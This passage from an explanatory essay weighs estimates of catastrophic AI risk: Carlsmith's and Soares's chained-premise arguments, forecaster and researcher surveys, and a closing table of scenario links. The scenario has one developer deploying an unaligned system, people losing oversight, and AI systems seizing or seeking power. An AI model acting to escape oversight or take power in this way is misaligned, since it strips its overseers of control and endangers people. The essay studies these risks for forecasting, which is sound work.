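| Overall estimate | A little above 5%, later above 10% | Above 77% | 1% |

The superforecasters' overall estimate is five times the product of their separate answers. Soares has a similar gap. He got 77% from the version with three premises, and he took his lower result from the version with six as a sign that he had made the error himself. Some of the superforecasters' gap may have another cause, because the product of the median answers to six questions needn't equal the median estimate for all six together.

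Method explains only part of the disagreement, however. Carlsmith and Soares also disagree about how hard alignment is (the third premise) and whether people would recover from a first disaster (the fifth). If Carlsmith adopted Soares's numbers for these two premises and kept his own for the rest, his result would rise from 5% to 27%. The superforecasters thought alignment was harder than Carlsmith did, but they were far more confident that people would contain the damage.

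Soares expects few warnings, because he thinks a system able to do a trillion dollars' worth of damage would usually be able to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, and cites his prediction that the coronavirus pandemic wouldn't lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith points instead to the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. He thinks that if an AI system tried to kill everyone and killed 50 million people before it was stopped, the response could include research bans and even threats of war. Soares agrees that such an event might change minds, but thinks a near miss of that size is unlikely.

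The events of 2026 partly support Carlsmith. Agents that did no lasting physical harm still led OpenAI to interrupt its training. But no government banned anything, and the White House accord that followed was voluntary.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives a third view in the Alignment Newsletter. He used his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, then raised this to about 4%. He was somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies, but called the difference tiny compared with the uncertainty.

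People can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate the probability of a long chain, because vivid details like those in *AI 2027* make it seem more likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. The claim that a company keeps using a suspect system must be at least as likely as the claim that it does so after a leaked memo and a 6–4 vote, even if the second claim is more convincing. Carlsmith had this doubt about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go."

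Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps doesn't always penalise long arguments unfairly. It is the right way to judge Carlsmith's example, a prediction that on New Year's Day a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them.

Soares proposes writing the case for survival as a chain too, which is a useful test. Perhaps survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. If the chances of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, multiplying them gives only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith rightly objects that people might survive without meeting all three conditions. But the same objection applies to a chain that ends in catastrophe, because multiplying its steps assumes that catastrophe requires every one of them.

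### What surveys and panels have found

Surveys avoid the problem by asking for a single number, but the reasons behind that number remain unclear. The newest large panel of forecasters is in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers an MIT expert study, and SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of the public. The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from 2023, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives its exact question and result. The oldest figures come from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, and Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the results.

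| When | Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2026 | AI experts on a standing panel | An AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Late 2025 | 272 experts in AI, policy and governance | Catastrophic harm by 2030 from each of 24 AI risks | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 |
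| October 2025 | 1,770 American adults | Whether AI will destroy humanity, and whether it will become too advanced for people to control | 53% and 63% said somewhat or very likely |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters and AI experts | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Medians of 0.38% and 3% |

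The questions behind these figures are too different for the figures to show a trend. The MIT experts' high numbers for 2030 depend on a low threshold for catastrophe, which IDM explains could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, its median expert gave 62%. If those experts are right, a serious warning is likely, but it may not come before a fast take-off.

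Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. When the audience of a Harvard event on the subject answered a slightly reworded version of the same question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference from the researchers' 5% to the audience having chosen to attend. AI experts may likewise have entered the field because they were worried. Superforecasters have less reason to be biased, but they earned their reputation on questions that resolve much sooner than 2100.

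The researchers' mean estimate is three times their median because a minority gave very high numbers. The median better represents the typical researcher, but quoting it alone leaves that minority out.

More recently, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the researchers' question to 241 AI models. Their answers add little, since the models learned from what people have written on the subject. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. This doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, since even a 5% chance of extinction might be reason enough to slow down.

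None of these surveys has a question about a developer that automates its research, pulls ahead and loses control. Questions about deaths include other cases, such as terrorists who use AI to make a virus, and leave out cases where people could lose control permanently without a mass killing, as they do in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario about competing systems. The superforecasters' 1% is a closer match because it concerns AI systems that seize power, but it also covers cases where no developer has pulled ahead.

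The YouGov question about control is closer to the scenario's fifth link, but it measures how many people are worried, not how likely they think the outcome is. Among individual experts, Paul Christiano has made the most relevant statement. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." This covers the last two links, and it is striking because Christiano used to argue that no small group was likely to outpace the rest of the world. But he gives no number and doesn't say that one developer must be ahead.

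Other researchers did give numbers in 2026, all for extinction. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance above 10% within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These people know the technology well, but journalists quoted them because they were alarmed, so their estimates are weak evidence of what most researchers think.

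The Forecasting Research Institute results are the best evidence on how speed affects the risk. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, and the median expert's estimate of the risk is five times as high as in the slow scenario. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this is because society would have less time to adapt. But the scenarios differ in ability as well as speed, since AI in the slow one is still only a capable assistant in 2030, so the results can't show how much safer the same powerful systems would be if they arrived gradually.

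### What changes if a link fails

If any link fails, this scenario doesn't happen. That may do much less to reduce the chance that people permanently lose control.

In the example with six links at 70%, the first three have a 34% chance of all holding, and all six have a 12% chance. Suppose that if any of the first three fails, each of the last three has a 50% chance instead of 70%. This adds 66% × 12.5%, or about 8%. The total chance of a permanent loss of control is then 20%, and two fifths of it lies outside the scenario. The numbers are invented, but they show why someone can reject the single-leader scenario and still worry about losing control.

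Carlsmith describes how failures could keep getting worse while everyone watches, even if AI improves gradually, because a reliable method of alignment might cost too much for competing companies to adopt. People might also compromise by sharing power with AI systems they can't remove. He thinks the situation would already be dire by then, and he doubts the compromise would last, since the systems would still have reasons to seek more power.

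| Link | What happens if it fails | Does this prevent catastrophe? | Does the link depend on a fast take-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Competition lowers safety effort | Developers test for longer and can afford to wait | No, but it makes catastrophe less likely. A careful developer could still miss a hidden fault | No |
| 2. AI automates AI research and speeds it up | Progress continues at roughly the human pace | No. It delays the danger and gives people more time to learn from failures | This link is what would cause one |
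| 3. One developer's lead grows | Several developers have systems of similar ability | No. It changes the form, since several unaligned systems could take power together. An aligned rival might help people resist | Largely, because a short lead matters much more when progress is fast |
| 4. The system is unaligned and the developer deploys it anyway | The system has the intended goals, or stays switched off | Yes for this system, but its owners could use an aligned one to seize power, and another developer could deploy an unaligned one | No, though a fast take-off leaves less time for testing |
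| 5. People lose oversight | People notice the fault and can correct or stop the system | Yes, for as long as they keep that ability and are willing to use it | Partly. People can also lose oversight slowly by handing over more and more work |
| 6. Nobody can reverse the loss | People regain control after a period without it | It prevents a permanent loss of control, but many people could die first | Partly. A slower take-off gives people longer to act, but they may depend on the system by then |
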